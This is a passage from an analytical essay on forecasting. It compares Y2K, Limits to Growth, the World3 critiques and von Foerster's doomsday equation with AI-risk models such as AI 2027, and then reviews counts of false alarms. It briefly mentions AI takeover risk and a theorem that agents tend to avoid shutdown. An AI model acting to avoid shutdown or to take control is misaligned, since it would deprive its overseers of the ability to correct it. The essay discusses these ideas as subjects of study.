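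Quiggin also thinks the evidence was clear before 1 January 2000. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35 percent of failures would occur during 1999, as accounting programs began to deal with the following year. That implies about twice as many failures from 2000 on. Since nobody reported a critical system failure in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was also zero. This is a good argument against starting new repairs late in 1999, but a poor one against earlier repairs, because they may be why 1999 was so quiet.

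The comparison with Italy is harder to answer. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) offers several explanations. Countries that started late did a great deal of work in the last two months, using tools and experience from countries that had started early. Multinational companies repaired their systems everywhere. Some organisations set their clocks back, and others switched to manual operation for the night. Thomas adds that automatic tools cut the cost of repairs from a dollar or two per line of code to a few cents.

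Italy also did more than Quiggin's account suggests. According to figures Thomas quotes from the International Y2K Cooperation Center, Italy spent $2.5 billion in 1999. The center used telephone lines as a rough measure of how many computers a country had. Italy spent about $97 per line that year, about half the $195 spent in the United States, although the Americans had already spent heavily before then.

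Deseret News reported another explanation from Bennett, that people abroad were too embarrassed to report their problems. He may be right about small faults, but a country can't hide a long power cut or a collapsed bank, so underreporting can't explain the absence of large ones.

Quiggin replies that if Italy could rely on other countries' work, Australia should have done so too. But some country had to do the work before others could rely on it. His evidence also covers the ordinary PCs in schools and small shops, whose owners could reset the date by hand, much better than it covers the computers in banks and benefits agencies. Those ran programs that the organisations had written for themselves over decades, and nobody abroad was going to repair them. Quiggin accepts that critical systems needed a vigorous effort. For everything else he recommends "fix on failure", which means repairing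 systems only after they break.

Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, collected the evidence that best separates the two groups. In 1996 he was worried enough to choose a secluded house with a wood stove and a well. In July 1998 he put the chance of serious national disruption at about 5 percent and the chance of no measurable economic damage at 20 percent. His university then surveyed its departments, which included hospital clinics, laboratories with particle accelerators and colleges run like hotels. Three weeks before the deadline, in *The Millennium Bug*, Anderson (1999) reported that none of the bugs found so far would have seriously harmed the university's operations, even if everyone had ignored them until January. He still expected some risk to the economy and public safety, but thought it was minor in Britain.

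The most frightening predictions concerned embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and factory machines. Late in 1998, experts projected that 2 to 3 percent of them would fail. A year later, after more testing, the projection was 0.001 percent. By one British estimate, the world had about 7 billion embedded systems in 1996, so the first figure implied at least 140 million failures and the second about 70,000. The first projection was too high by a factor of more than a thousand. Repairs had little to do with the difference; engineers had assumed that far more chips depended on the date than actually did.

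Y2K was therefore partly an averted harm and partly a false alarm. Some large organisations would have had serious trouble without repairs, but the date was never going to end civilisation. Nobody knows how much of the money went to needed repairs and how much to the false alarm, because nobody studied it seriously afterwards. Quiggin found that Australia accounted for A$12 billion in a 17-page report that did not compare costs and benefits. Phillimore and Davison (2002), in *A precautionary tale*, also noticed how little people discussed whether the spending had been justified. Most just said it was worth it to be on the safe side. Phillimore and Davison point out that the companies and governments that acted on this principle routinely rejected it when environmentalists applied it to global warming.

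### How to recognise an averted harm

A warning that people heed tends to look like a false alarm afterwards. January 2000 would have been quiet whether the Y2K danger was real and the repairs worked, or there was no danger at all. The quiet had a probability near 1 under both explanations, so by Bayes' rule it barely favours either. The same ambiguity lets people claim credit for preventing harm that was never going to happen. Interviewed in the BBC's *How the UK coped with the millennium bug 15 years ago*, a critic named Finkelstein compared the Y2K industry to a man who sells tiger repellent on a London high street and boasts that no tiger has hurt his customers.

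Comparing repaired computers with unrepaired ones can show whether the Y2K repairs prevented failures. If, for example, 30 of every 1,000 unrepaired computers failed and 1 of every 1,000 repaired ones did, the repairs prevented about 29 failures per 1,000 computers. If the two rates were equal, the repairs prevented nothing. This comparison works only if the two groups had similar computers to begin with and the unrepaired group did not benefit from the other group's repairs. Italy, which made few repairs, may have avoided failures because other countries repaired their computers, just as an unvaccinated child may stay healthy because everyone else in town has had the vaccine.

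Thomas describes a case that is close to a proper experiment. On the last day of 1996, a leap year, the software at an aluminium plant could not handle day 366. It shut the plant down and damaged equipment. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software, but its staff heard about the failure in time and overrode the system by hand. The warning clearly averted harm, because the first plant shows what would have happened without it.

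Tests that trigger the failure under controlled conditions are nearly as good, so the Swedish reactor test is better evidence than a minister's assurance. Small early failures are also useful evidence if they have the same cause as the large one people fear.

Without evidence of this kind, anybody could excuse any failed prediction by saying the warning worked. At a minimum, someone must have acted on the warning in a way that could have prevented the harm. Y2K passes this test for large organisations. Malthus fails it because birth rates did not fall in response to his essay, and Ehrlich fails it because he had said action would be useless. Defenders of *The Limits to Growth* can't use this excuse to explain the continued growth of the world economy either, because governments never adopted the book's main advice.

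The people who warn about AI may one day use the same excuse. If companies slow down or add safeguards and no takeover follows, they will say that the precautions worked, and sceptics will say that the danger was imaginary. The argument will probably be harder to settle than it was for Y2K. Engineers could test for Y2K problems by setting a computer's clock forward and seeing what broke. Testers can put today's AI systems in situations where they might misbehave, but this gives only indirect evidence of what a much more capable system would do. And if the precautions apply everywhere, there will be no country that did little, as Italy did about Y2K, to use as a comparison.

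| Case | Claim | Deadline | Outcome | Reason for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malthus (1798) | Population always presses on the food supply, so most people stay poor | None, since he thought it was already true | Population grew about eightfold and living standards rose | Industry and better farming raised output, and richer parents had fewer children |
| Ehrlich (1968) | Hundreds of millions will starve, whatever anyone does | The 1970s | Famines killed a few million people in that decade | New crops and farming methods, mostly under way before the book |
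| *The Limits to Growth* (1972) | Without major change growth will stop, most probably in a collapse | About 2072 | Undecided, though the world economy is still growing | Too early to say |
| Y2K (1990s) | Computers will fail together, with effects from a nuisance to the end of civilisation | 1 January 2000 | Hundreds of reported faults, very few of them serious | Repairs to large systems, and exaggerated fears about embedded chips and small users |

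## Whether models of AI risk repeat the faults economists found in World3

Nobody can settle the main claim of *The Limits to Growth* for decades, but economists have already criticized the method used to reach it. If their criticisms are right, World3 was a bad model even if growth does end before 2072, because a bad model can be right by luck. Critics of AI forecasts make some of the same complaints, and we can already check whether they apply to particular models.

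### The charge of no data

William Nordhaus, then a young economist at Yale, published "World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data" in 1973. He criticized World2, Forrester's smaller model, rather than World3 because the technical report on World3 was not yet out. He counted 43 variables and 22 nonlinear relationships in World2 and wrote, in a passage Bardi quotes in Resilience, that Forrester had drawn none of them from "actual data or empirical studies".

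Nordhaus gave a more colourful version of this criticism in *On Growth* (Oltmans, 1974), a book of interviews. He compared the MIT team to people who announce a cure for cancer because their computer predicts one, then admit that they did no research and just thought about the problem. He said that until somebody tested the model, it might as well describe an ant colony or life on Mars.

Nordhaus's main example was population. He read Forrester as assuming that population grows faster as people get richer, while almost every study had found the opposite. Nordhaus said that correcting this assumption alone gave entirely different results.

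Forrester and his colleagues Gilbert Low and Nathaniel Mass replied in 1974 that Nordhaus had taken a single relationship out of Forrester's model and plotted it with food, pollution and crowding held constant. In a full run these all change together, and birth rates fall as income rises, much as they do in Nordhaus's own data. This is a good answer, and Nordhaus's criticism applies even less to World3, because parents in that model want fewer children as they get richer.

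Forrester's general view of data is harder to defend. He thought social scientists already had far more information than they used, but lacked a theory of how the parts of a society fit together. Edwards, in *The World in a Machine*, a history of global modelling, quotes him as saying that it is "far more serious" to omit an important relationship than to include it inaccurately. Forrester compared this approach to that of a manager, who has to act on whatever he knows. The rule is sensible for deciding what to put in a model, but it gives no measure of how wrong the results might be. In *American Scientist*, Hayes contrasts World3 with climate models, which several hundred researchers had spent forty years checking against carefully kept measurements. About a dozen people built World3 in a year or two, and they published no statistical analysis of the errors in its constants.

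### Prices and technical progress

Nordhaus also objected that Forrester had left out how people respond to scarcity. When a resource runs short in World2, its price does not rise, companies do not recycle, and people keep going over the cliff like "dumb lemmings".

A group at the University of Sussex made a similar complaint about World3 in *Models of Doom* (1973), written with early access to the technical documentation. Two of the group's members, Julien and Freeman, summarised the dispute for a conference of business planners in *Malthus in, Malthus out?* (1974), including the World3 team's defence. In real life, a shortage raises the price, and the higher price changes what people do. The team argued that World3 does not need prices because it goes directly from the shortage to the response. Julien and Freeman answered that price changes often amplify a shortage psychologically. The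 team's shortcut is reasonable in principle, but it works only if the modelled response is as varied as the real one. In World3, the main response to scarce ore is to spend more capital on digging.

Technical progress was the bigger omission. Nordhaus told Oltmans that the output people got from the same labour, capital, land and resources had risen by 1.5 to 3 percent a year for a century. In Forrester's model it did not rise. Meadows and colleagues replied to the Sussex group that they had built technology into every relationship, but only technology that was already feasible. *From The Limits to Growth to Greenhouse Gas Emissions Pathways* (Cassen and Cointe, 2022) reports that Meadows and colleagues were uneasy about staking society's future on inventions that did not exist and whose side effects nobody could assess.

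That caution determines the result, because in World3 growth compounds every year and improvements in technology do not. Resources that would last 250 years at the initial rate of use last only about 60 if use grows 4 percent a year along with output. But if resource use per unit of output falls by a fixed percentage every year, total use grows at roughly 4 percent minus that percentage.

| Yearly fall in resource use per unit of output | Years until resources run out |
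|---|---|
| 0% | 60 |
| 1% | 71 |
| 2% | 90 |
| 3% | 125 |
| 4% | 250 |
| 5% | Never |

If resource use per unit of output falls by 5 percent a year, total use shrinks by 1 percent a year. All future use then adds up to 100 years' worth at today's rate (1/0.01), and another 150 years' worth stays in the ground forever. Resources never run out if the yearly fall is above 4.4 percent. A single cut, even a large one, only delays exhaustion. In some runs Meadows and colleagues made a one-time cut to a quarter of the original use per unit, which in this example postpones exhaustion from 60 years to 93.

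The economists' assumption may not be realistic either. Energy use per unit of world output has typically fallen by 1 or 2 percent a year, far less than 4.4 percent. To avoid exhaustion at 4 percent growth, the economists must also assume Simon's new deposits and substitutes. But a reader told only that "the computer" predicts collapse would have missed the assumption that mattered most.

Robert Boyd, a biologist at the University of California, Davis, demonstrated this with World2 in *Science* in August 1972. He added a technology variable that raised crop yields and cut both pollution and the need for resources, and he made birth rates fall as living standards rose. The collapse disappeared. This result followed from the technological optimist's assumptions he had added to Forrester's equations, and Boyd did not take it as proof that technology would save the world. *Limits to Growth Revisited*,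 Hecox's 1976 survey of the dispute, cites a similar exercise by three Dutch researchers, who added a social response to worsening conditions.

### Results fixed by the assumptions

The Sussex group found World3 especially sensitive to its assumptions about capital and resources. Meadows's team had assumed that factories and machines last 14 years on average. If they lasted 21 years, capital would accumulate faster and the modelled world would collapse in 1970. Meadows concluded that 14 years was probably about right, since no collapse had happened. That is a legitimate use of evidence, but the result also shows that a modest error in one number could move the collapse by half a century.

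Other modellers soon reached different conclusions. A team at the Bariloche Foundation in Argentina assumed that the world could meet everybody's basic needs without breaching environmental limits, then used a model to find out how. The economist Wassily Leontief, working for the United Nations, found no insurmountable physical barriers to the development of poor countries in the twentieth century. Julien and Freeman summed up this variation as "The model is the message", and in 1977 the demographer Nathan Keyfitz told colleagues that world models gave results ranging from mass starvation to universal prosperity (Keyfitz (1977), in *Understanding World Models*).

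In *Out of Control* (1994), Kevin Kelly, the first executive editor of *Wired*, describes asking Donella Meadows what happened when the team started the model in 1600 or 1800 instead of 1900. She said they had never tried. Kelly was astonished, because people who build forecasting models routinely check whether their models can reproduce the past. Meadows also told him that the model could not simulate the shift from farming to industry, or from industry to whatever comes next. He concluded that World3 collapses because it is good at collapsing. A programmer building the game *SimLife* had told him that complex artificial worlds "do like to collapse", and that his own had never run for longer than a day.

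Kelly's test is a little harsh, because a model can be useful without reproducing conditions it was not built to represent. But the team claimed that collapse was the basic behaviour of the world system, and the world had by then been through several centuries of growth and at least one complete change in how people produce things. If the model could not reproduce such a change in the past, its failure to predict one in the future was weak evidence that none would come.

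In *The Pretence of Knowledge*, his Nobel lecture in economics, Hayek (1974) complained that the media had given *The Limits to Growth* enormous publicity but kept silent about the "devastating criticism" from experts. He did not examine the model himself, but cited other economists who had. He spent most of the lecture attacking his own profession. He thought economists had caused the inflation of the 1970s by trusting a theory of employment merely because they could measure everything in it.

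He called his alternative pattern prediction. Someone who knows the rules of a ball game can predict what kinds of moves the players will make. But to predict the winner, they would need to know the state of every player's attention, heart and muscles, which nobody can find out. Markets are like this on a much larger scale, so economists can predict general features of what will happen but seldom the exact numbers.

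Hayek's argument is less damaging to *The Limits to Growth* than he intended. The team had said that no one should read exact dates off its curves, and claimed to know only the general pattern. His argument also conflicts with Nordhaus's. Nordhaus wanted every relationship to come from data, while Hayek warned that scientists who accept only what they can measure will ignore real causes. Together, the two arguments suggest that a modeller without good data should include the important causes and draw a less precise conclusion. The team did the first but only partly did the second.

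### Nordhaus's second review

Twenty years later, the sequel, *Beyond the Limits*, used nearly the same model. *Lethal Model 2* (Nordhaus 1992) still criticized it harshly. The sequel proposed a world with industrial output of $350 per person, which it compared to South Korea's. Nordhaus pointed out that the average South Korean income was $7,190. Dennis Meadows, who co-wrote both books, told him that the $350 referred to consumer goods in 1968 dollars. Nordhaus calculated that, on that basis, the figure was too low by a factor of 11 rather than 58.

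On the main question he had become much milder. He no longer accused the modellers of having no data, and he praised their documentation. He also built a small growth model of his own, in which living standards do fall if technology never improves. He listed four "lethal conditions", any one of which would be enough to end growth:

- The economy cannot do without some natural resource that is running out.
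- It cannot grow food without a fixed amount of land.
- Population increases whenever incomes rise.
- Industry releases a pollutant that builds up until it reaches a catastrophic threshold.

Each condition holds only if technology does not improve in the right way. Nordhaus then calculated how much general progress it would take to keep living standards rising when people can substitute one input for another. He assumed that labour contributes 60 percent of output, capital 20 percent, and land and natural resources 10 percent each. If population grows 1 percent a year and the use of natural resources shrinks by half a percent, productivity has to rise faster than

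0.2 × 1% + 0.1 × 0.5% = 0.25% a year

Rich countries had managed 1 to 2 percent. In this model, people slowly become poorer until society dies out if progress stays slightly below the threshold, and they become richer forever if it stays slightly above. We can't determine by computation which side of the threshold the world is on.

So Nordhaus concluded that the dispute was about facts. He wrote that economists would have gone too far if they had called the team's pessimistic scenario impossible. A price can signal scarcity, but it can't prevent a shortage of something the economy can't do without. When he considered newer fears about the climate and the ozone layer, he also rejected the track-record argument in passing, writing that boys had mistakenly cried wolf before but that this did not mean the woods were safe.

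### Cowen's demand for a model

People who warn about AI risk were first criticized for having no model at all. In May 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen said on the podcast *EconTalk* that nobody had produced a model of existential risk from AI after some twenty years of serious discussion. He said that people worried about Covid-19 or climate change had published models, which others could inspect and test against data, while people worried about AI wrote very long essays that piled one argument on another. He asked them to write down their models so that everyone could argue about the assumptions.

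That was an overstatement. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had broken the argument into six steps, from whether people could build powerful AI agents by 2070 to whether humanity's loss of control would be an existential catastrophe. He gave each step a probability, conditional on the ones before it, and multiplied them:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

He later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. In the same year Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in many simple environments, most goals make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown.

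Neither of these meets Cowen's second demand, that somebody test the model against data. Carlsmith makes clear that his six numbers are his own judgements, and "measurement without data" would describe them well. The theorem concerns perfectly rational agents in simplified settings, and real AI systems may behave differently.

An argument about AI may not need a model. Yudkowsky often compares humanity to an amateur playing a chess champion. We can be sure the amateur will lose without predicting a single move. This is Hayek's pattern prediction, and it is a good form of reasoning. But we are sure about chess because champions have beaten amateurs many thousands of times, and we have no record of encounters with superhuman AI. Cowen's demand for a model is therefore fair to anyone who offers a precise probability or a date, but it is much less of a problem for someone who argues only that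 the danger is serious enough to prepare for.

### The curve in AI 2027

The AI Futures Project published a model with *AI 2027*. Part of the model relied on a METR measure called the time horizon. METR gives AI systems software tasks, records how long skilled people need for the same tasks, and finds the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. In March 2025, METR reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster in 2024.

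The forecasters extended this trend until it reached an AI that could replace the best human programmers. In one version of the forecast the doubling time stays constant. In another, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The blogger titotal, a physicist, examined the second version in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025). If the first doubling takes a time T, all the doublings together take

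T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T/(1 − 0.9) = 10T

Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into ten times the first doubling period. If the first doubling takes six months, the time horizon becomes infinite after five years.

This makes the starting point almost irrelevant. If AI can now do one-hour tasks and the first doubling takes six months, reaching tasks of 20,000 hours, or about ten years of one person's work, takes a little over 14 doublings. That is about seven years with a constant doubling time and a little less than four with shrinking doubling times. If today's AI could do only one-second tasks, the constant trend would take six years longer, but the shrinking one only about ten months longer. Making today's AI 3,600 times worse hardly changes the second forecast, so that forecast clearly depends much more on the assumed curve than on the measurements.

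The resemblance to World3 is close. *The Limits to Growth* also reported that World3's main result survived large changes in the inputs, and presented this as a sign that the result was reliable. titotal thought the evidence for the accelerating curve was poor and objected to people basing important life decisions on such a model, but did not claim to know that powerful AI was far away.

Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, two of the forecasters, replied that titotal had found some real mistakes, and paid a $500 reward for them. They still considered 2027 a serious possibility. They also defended the assumption that each doubling takes less time than the last. A programmer who can manage a one-month project needs few new skills to manage a two-month one, so later doublings may be easier than earlier ones. An AI that could do every task a person can, however long, would have an infinite time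 horizon by this measure, so the curve has to become infinite at some date if such an AI ever arrives.

These are good reasons to expect some acceleration, but they do not support choosing 10 percent over 5 percent, and 5 percent would double the time to infinity. Past growth does not settle the matter either. Eleven doublings at a steady seven months take 77 months, while eleven that each take 10 percent less time than the one before, ending with one of four months, take about 79. Both curves rise by roughly the same amount between 2019 and 2025 and then diverge. Kelly's test is therefore easier for this model to pass than it was for World3, but passing it does not show which curve is right.

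One difference favours the AI forecasters. World3's collapse disappears if we add steady technical progress that is fast enough, but powerful AI still arrives if we drop the assumption that each doubling takes less time than the last, about three years later in this example. That assumption affects the date far more than whether powerful AI arrives at all.

The dates have moved in both directions since then. In December 2025 the group published a new model that put the full automation of programming several years later than the old one had, mainly because it predicted less help from AI in the meantime. In its update of 10 November 2026 the group moved the date earlier, to 2027, more because of METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up than because of any curve. The group's model had implied that such a speed-up was very unlikely, so it erred, but in the opposite direction from the one critics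 of AI alarm would expect.

### A doomsday that passed in November 2026

Three days after that update, a much older forecast expired. In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois published a paper in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had collected estimates of world population for the past two thousand years and found that one equation fitted them well:

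N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and the population approaches infinity. Von Foerster and his coauthors wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but be squeezed to death. The equation was serious, but the date was partly a joke, since it was also von Foerster's 115th birthday.

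Someone who checked the equation's forecast after thirty years would have found it very accurate. It gives 5.0 billion people for 1990, when there were about 5.3 billion. But it gives 6.9 billion for 2000, when there were just over 6 billion, and almost 27 billion for 2020, when there were fewer than 8 billion. By 2020 it implied population growth of 14 percent a year, while the actual rate was about 1 percent.

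Von Foerster's equation describes a feedback loop in which the population's percentage growth rate rises as the population gets larger, because he thought that larger populations cooperate better against nature. Economists later gave a similar explanation, that more people have more ideas, and the better technology that results feeds more people. Simon would have recognised the first part, that more people have more ideas. The loop broke when richer parents chose to have fewer children.

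In 2020 David Roodman, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, revived this kind of equation in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. He used the output of the world economy since 10,000 BC instead of population, and added random shocks. Without the shocks and a minor term, his equation is

dY/dt = s × Y^(1 + B)

Y is output and s is a constant. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is above 0, the growth rate rises as output grows, and Y becomes infinite at a definite date. Roodman's best estimate of B was about 0.55, and the median date at which output became infinite was 2047. He did not believe this would happen. He took the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable over long periods than economists usually assume, and could either take off or crash.

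Von Foerster's population model, Roodman's economic model and the accelerating version of the *AI 2027* forecast all follow this equation with different values of B. Each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before.

| Forecast | What grows | B | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time to infinity, in first doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster (1960) | Population | 1.01 | 50% | 2 |
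| Roodman (2020) | World output | 0.55 | 68% | 3.2 |
| *AI 2027*, accelerating version | Time horizon of AI | 0.15 | 90% | 10 |
| Exponential growth | Anything | 0 | 100% | Never |

The failure of the first forecast does not refute the others, because the growth it predicted depended on people having more children. Children take twenty years to become researchers, and parents who could afford more of them decided not to have them. A company that earns money from AI can buy more chips and run more copies of its AI researchers within months. If AI can do the research, the feedback loop that stopped in the 1960s could start again without any births.

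AI progress could also slow down, because new ideas tend to get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping computer chips improving at the usual pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Suppose that every time the total research effort to date doubles, AI systems become 2^r times as productive at research. If r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last, but if r is below 1, each takes longer, even with AI doing all the work. As in Nordhaus's 1992 model, the outcome is very different depending on whether a single number is above or below a threshold, so we have to measure that number.

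### Which charges carry over

AI forecasters have better data than Forrester had. METR tested AI systems on about 170 tasks, timed people on many of the same ones and published margins of error. The charge of measurement without data still applies to the inputs that most affect the forecast dates, such as how quickly doubling times shrink and how much AI speeds up research. In 2025 the forecasters based these inputs largely on their own judgement. By November 2026 they had an outside estimate of the research speedup for one company.

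The complaint that World3 left out prices applies only partly to models of AI risk. A forecast that extends a curve leaves out most of what people might do in response, including laws, strikes and public anger. The AI Futures Project partly deals with this by making its forecast conditional on no deliberate slowdown. But adding prices to World3 makes collapse less likely, because people use less copper when it becomes scarce and expensive, while adding them to a model of AI progress probably makes the progress faster, because investors build more AI when it is useful and earns money.

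Economists said World3 went wrong by not allowing for future inventions, whereas critics say AI forecasters count on too many. Anyone who makes both criticisms has to explain why technical progress is dependable in mining but doubtful in computing. One respectable explanation is that steady progress of 1 or 2 percent a year has more than a century of evidence behind it, while ever-faster progress does not. Nordhaus himself took this view. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* he looked for signs that computers were about to make growth explode, and concluded from data up to the 2010s that they were not. His conclusion was about the evidence at the time, and he proposed tests that anyone can repeat with newer figures.

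The charge that the assumptions fix the result is fair against anyone who cites 2027 because a curve reaches it. But it applies to less of the argument than it did with World3, whose equations produced the catastrophe itself, a fall in population as people die. The *AI 2027* timelines model outputs only a date for a very capable AI. The claim that such an AI might take control or kill people depends on separate arguments about what goals it would have and whether anyone could correct them. The timelines model could not show that the AI would be dangerous even if every curve were right, and errors in the curves would not weaken the separate arguments, though we might have longer to examine them.

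## How often warnings prove right, and what each kind of error costs

A bad model can still produce a correct warning, so some researchers ignore the reasoning behind warnings and count how many came true. Their results range from none to more than half, mostly because they collected their cases in different ways. Even with a perfect count, a government deciding whether to act on the next warning would also need to compare the harm from a false alarm with the harm from a false reassurance, which is a mistaken claim that something is safe or far off.

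### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) describes fourteen hazards, including asbestos, radiation and the chemicals that thin the ozone layer. In each case governments had early warnings and did too little. The editors also asked industry for examples of the opposite mistake, unnecessary regulation, but received none they considered suitable.

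Hansen and Tickner looked for examples themselves in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for a second volume in 2013. They searched for phrases such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts from universities, companies, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 cases that somebody had described as a false alarm, most of them from four works.

Hansen and Tickner then read the scientific reviews of each case. They found four false alarms, counting only cases in which regulators had acted against a suspected danger and later evidence gave "high confidence" (at least 67 percent) that the danger did not exist.

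| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only one of several dangers | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing the risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm that led to regulation | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

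The other three false alarms were about a maize disease that did not return on a large scale, the irradiation of food to kill germs, and the sweetener saccharin, which causes cancer in rats but apparently not in people.

The 28 real risks that had been listed as false alarms include global warming, the thinning of the ozone layer, and lung cancer from secondhand smoke. Steven Milloy, a critic of health scares, listed the link between hormone replacement therapy and breast cancer as a false alarm in 2001. The next year, researchers stopped part of a large American trial early, partly because women taking the hormones were developing more breast cancer.

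In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objected that the criteria in an earlier publication of the same review could label a risk "real" when nobody had shown any harm. For example, Hansen and his colleagues sometimes treated regulators' deliberately cautious upper estimates as true values, and statistical associations as proven causes. The standard of proof is also lopsided, because science can rarely show that something is harmless. The World Health Organization's cancer agency had classed only one substance as probably not causing cancer in people. A weak alarm can therefore stay "unsettled" for decades, as the 1959 scare over weedkiller on American cranberries has.

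The definition also leaves out false alarms that regulators rightly ignored. Health agencies kept recommending the MMR vaccine, so Hansen and Tickner do not count that scare as a false positive, but the warning was wrong and it persuaded some parents not to vaccinate their children. The track-record argument is about whether warnings come true, so such cases belong in the count. If all 11 unregulated alarms were false, the score would be 28 real dangers to 15 false ones. (They were not all false. The group includes the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.)

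Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with dangers that governments ignored. Their sample can't support this comparison, because it contains only alleged false alarms, and the agency collected the cases of ignored dangers separately. They did show that people who list false alarms make many mistakes, so such lists should be checked before anyone relies on them.

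### Counts from other lists

The sociologist Allan Mazur came closer to a fair sample by using somebody else's list. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, he took 31 health and technology cases between 1948 and 1971 from a 1977 study by Edward Lawless. Lawless had chosen them because they were controversial, and decades of later research had often changed the verdict. Mazur judged 18 of the warnings right and 13 wrong.

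That is 58 percent, although with so few cases the underlying rate could easily be anywhere between 40 and 75 percent. The warnings were all about health, and none predicted the end of civilisation. Experts also disagree about some of the verdicts. Hansen and Tickner took several alleged false alarms from Mazur's book and decided that two of them, mercury in fish and the flavouring MSG, were real risks.

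Mazur also looked for signs people could have used at the time to judge which warnings to believe. Warnings were more often true when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from a government official or a citizens' group. They were also more often true when they appeared on their own than when the public was already worried about other dangers. The amount of publicity a warning received made no difference to whether it was true.

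These signs are mixed for AI. Some warnings come from published tests of AI systems, but others come from open letters and television interviews, and the warnings are not isolated. The signs can also mislead. Rachel Carson was right in 1962 that the pesticide DDT harmed wildlife, even though she was a journalist writing soon after scares over cranberries and the drug thalidomide. Mazur drew the signs from the same 31 cases they describe, so nobody knows how well they would sort new cases.

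Sceptics have made their own counts. In an unpublished paper, *The Global Warming Alarm* (2011), the forecasting researchers Green and Armstrong searched for past episodes similar to the alarm about climate change. They collected 71 suggestions and kept 26. Each involved a forecast of human catastrophe from environmental damage, endorsed by experts, politicians and the media, and a call for strong action. They judged that none of the forecasts was accurate, and that governments acted in 23 cases and did harm in 20 of them.

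The statistician Gelman (2013), in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, liked the general method but checked the two cases he knew about. One was radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. Green and Armstrong had given the forecast of harm a score of −1, for an effect in the opposite direction, which would mean that radon saved lives. Gelman, who had worked on radon for years, believed it caused several thousand cancers a year in the United States. Hansen and Tickner also class it as a real risk.

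Green's definition of a false alarm explains part of the disagreement. In a column for The Gazette, he writes that all 26 alarms were false either completely or "to such an extent" that the remedies did much greater harm than the problem. By that standard, a real danger counts as a false alarm if the government responds to it badly. The count combines two separate questions, whether the danger was real and whether the response was worthwhile, so we cannot use it to measure how often warnings are right.

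Other lists do not try to be representative. The Washington Times (2019) reported on a collection of failed environmental predictions by Milloy, who had listed hormone therapy as a false alarm, and Myron Ebell of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. They wrote that none of the apocalyptic predictions whose date had passed had come true. The Washington Free Beacon's *Decades of Failed Eco-Pocalypse Predictions* quotes them calling the entries "notably wild predictions". Because the list includes only failed predictions, its failure rate is 100 percent, just as the environment agency's fourteen hazards were all real.

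| Cases | How they were chosen | Warnings judged right |
|---|---|---|
| 14 hazards in the 2001 European volume | Governments had ignored real warnings | 14 |
| 88 alleged false alarms | Somebody had called them unfounded | At least 28 |
| 31 health controversies | Another researcher had listed them as controversial | 18 |
| 26 environmental alarms | They resembled the alarm about climate change | 0 |

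The results follow the selection so closely that only the third row says much about how often warnings come true.

### Three warnings that came true

In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers. In 1930 two factory inspectors reported that about a quarter of the 363 asbestos workers in their survey had scarred lungs. Britain introduced dust controls in factories the following year but did not ban all asbestos until 1999. Mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, usually appears decades after exposure, and it was still killing about 2,500 people a year in Britain in the 2010s.

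Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923, a few months after a scientist at the US Public Health Service had warned that it could be a serious menace to health. In October 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey plant that made the additive. Sales stopped for a time, but in 1926 a government committee found no good grounds for a ban. The committee had studied drivers and garage workers for only a few months, and cautioned that longer use might reveal slower harm. For the next forty years most of the research came from Robert Kehoe, an industry-paid scientist who insisted that critics prove harm before anyone restricted the product.

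In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman showed that children with more lead in their teeth scored lower on intelligence tests. He later co-wrote the chapter on leaded petrol in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). The United States began reducing lead in petrol in the 1970s and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points.

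The warning about the ozone layer led to action much sooner. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere. Sunlight would break them up there and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third, far more than the theory had predicted by then. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. The ozone hole still opens every year, but it should recover by about 2066, according to a 2022 United Nations assessment.

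| Danger | Early warning | First major controls | Ban or phase-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 1898 | 1931 (Britain) | 1999 (Britain) |
| Leaded petrol | 1922 | 1970s (United States) | 1996 (United States), 2021 (worldwide) |
| Ozone loss | 1974 | 1978 (United States) | Treaty in 1987, with production in rich countries largely ending by 1996 |

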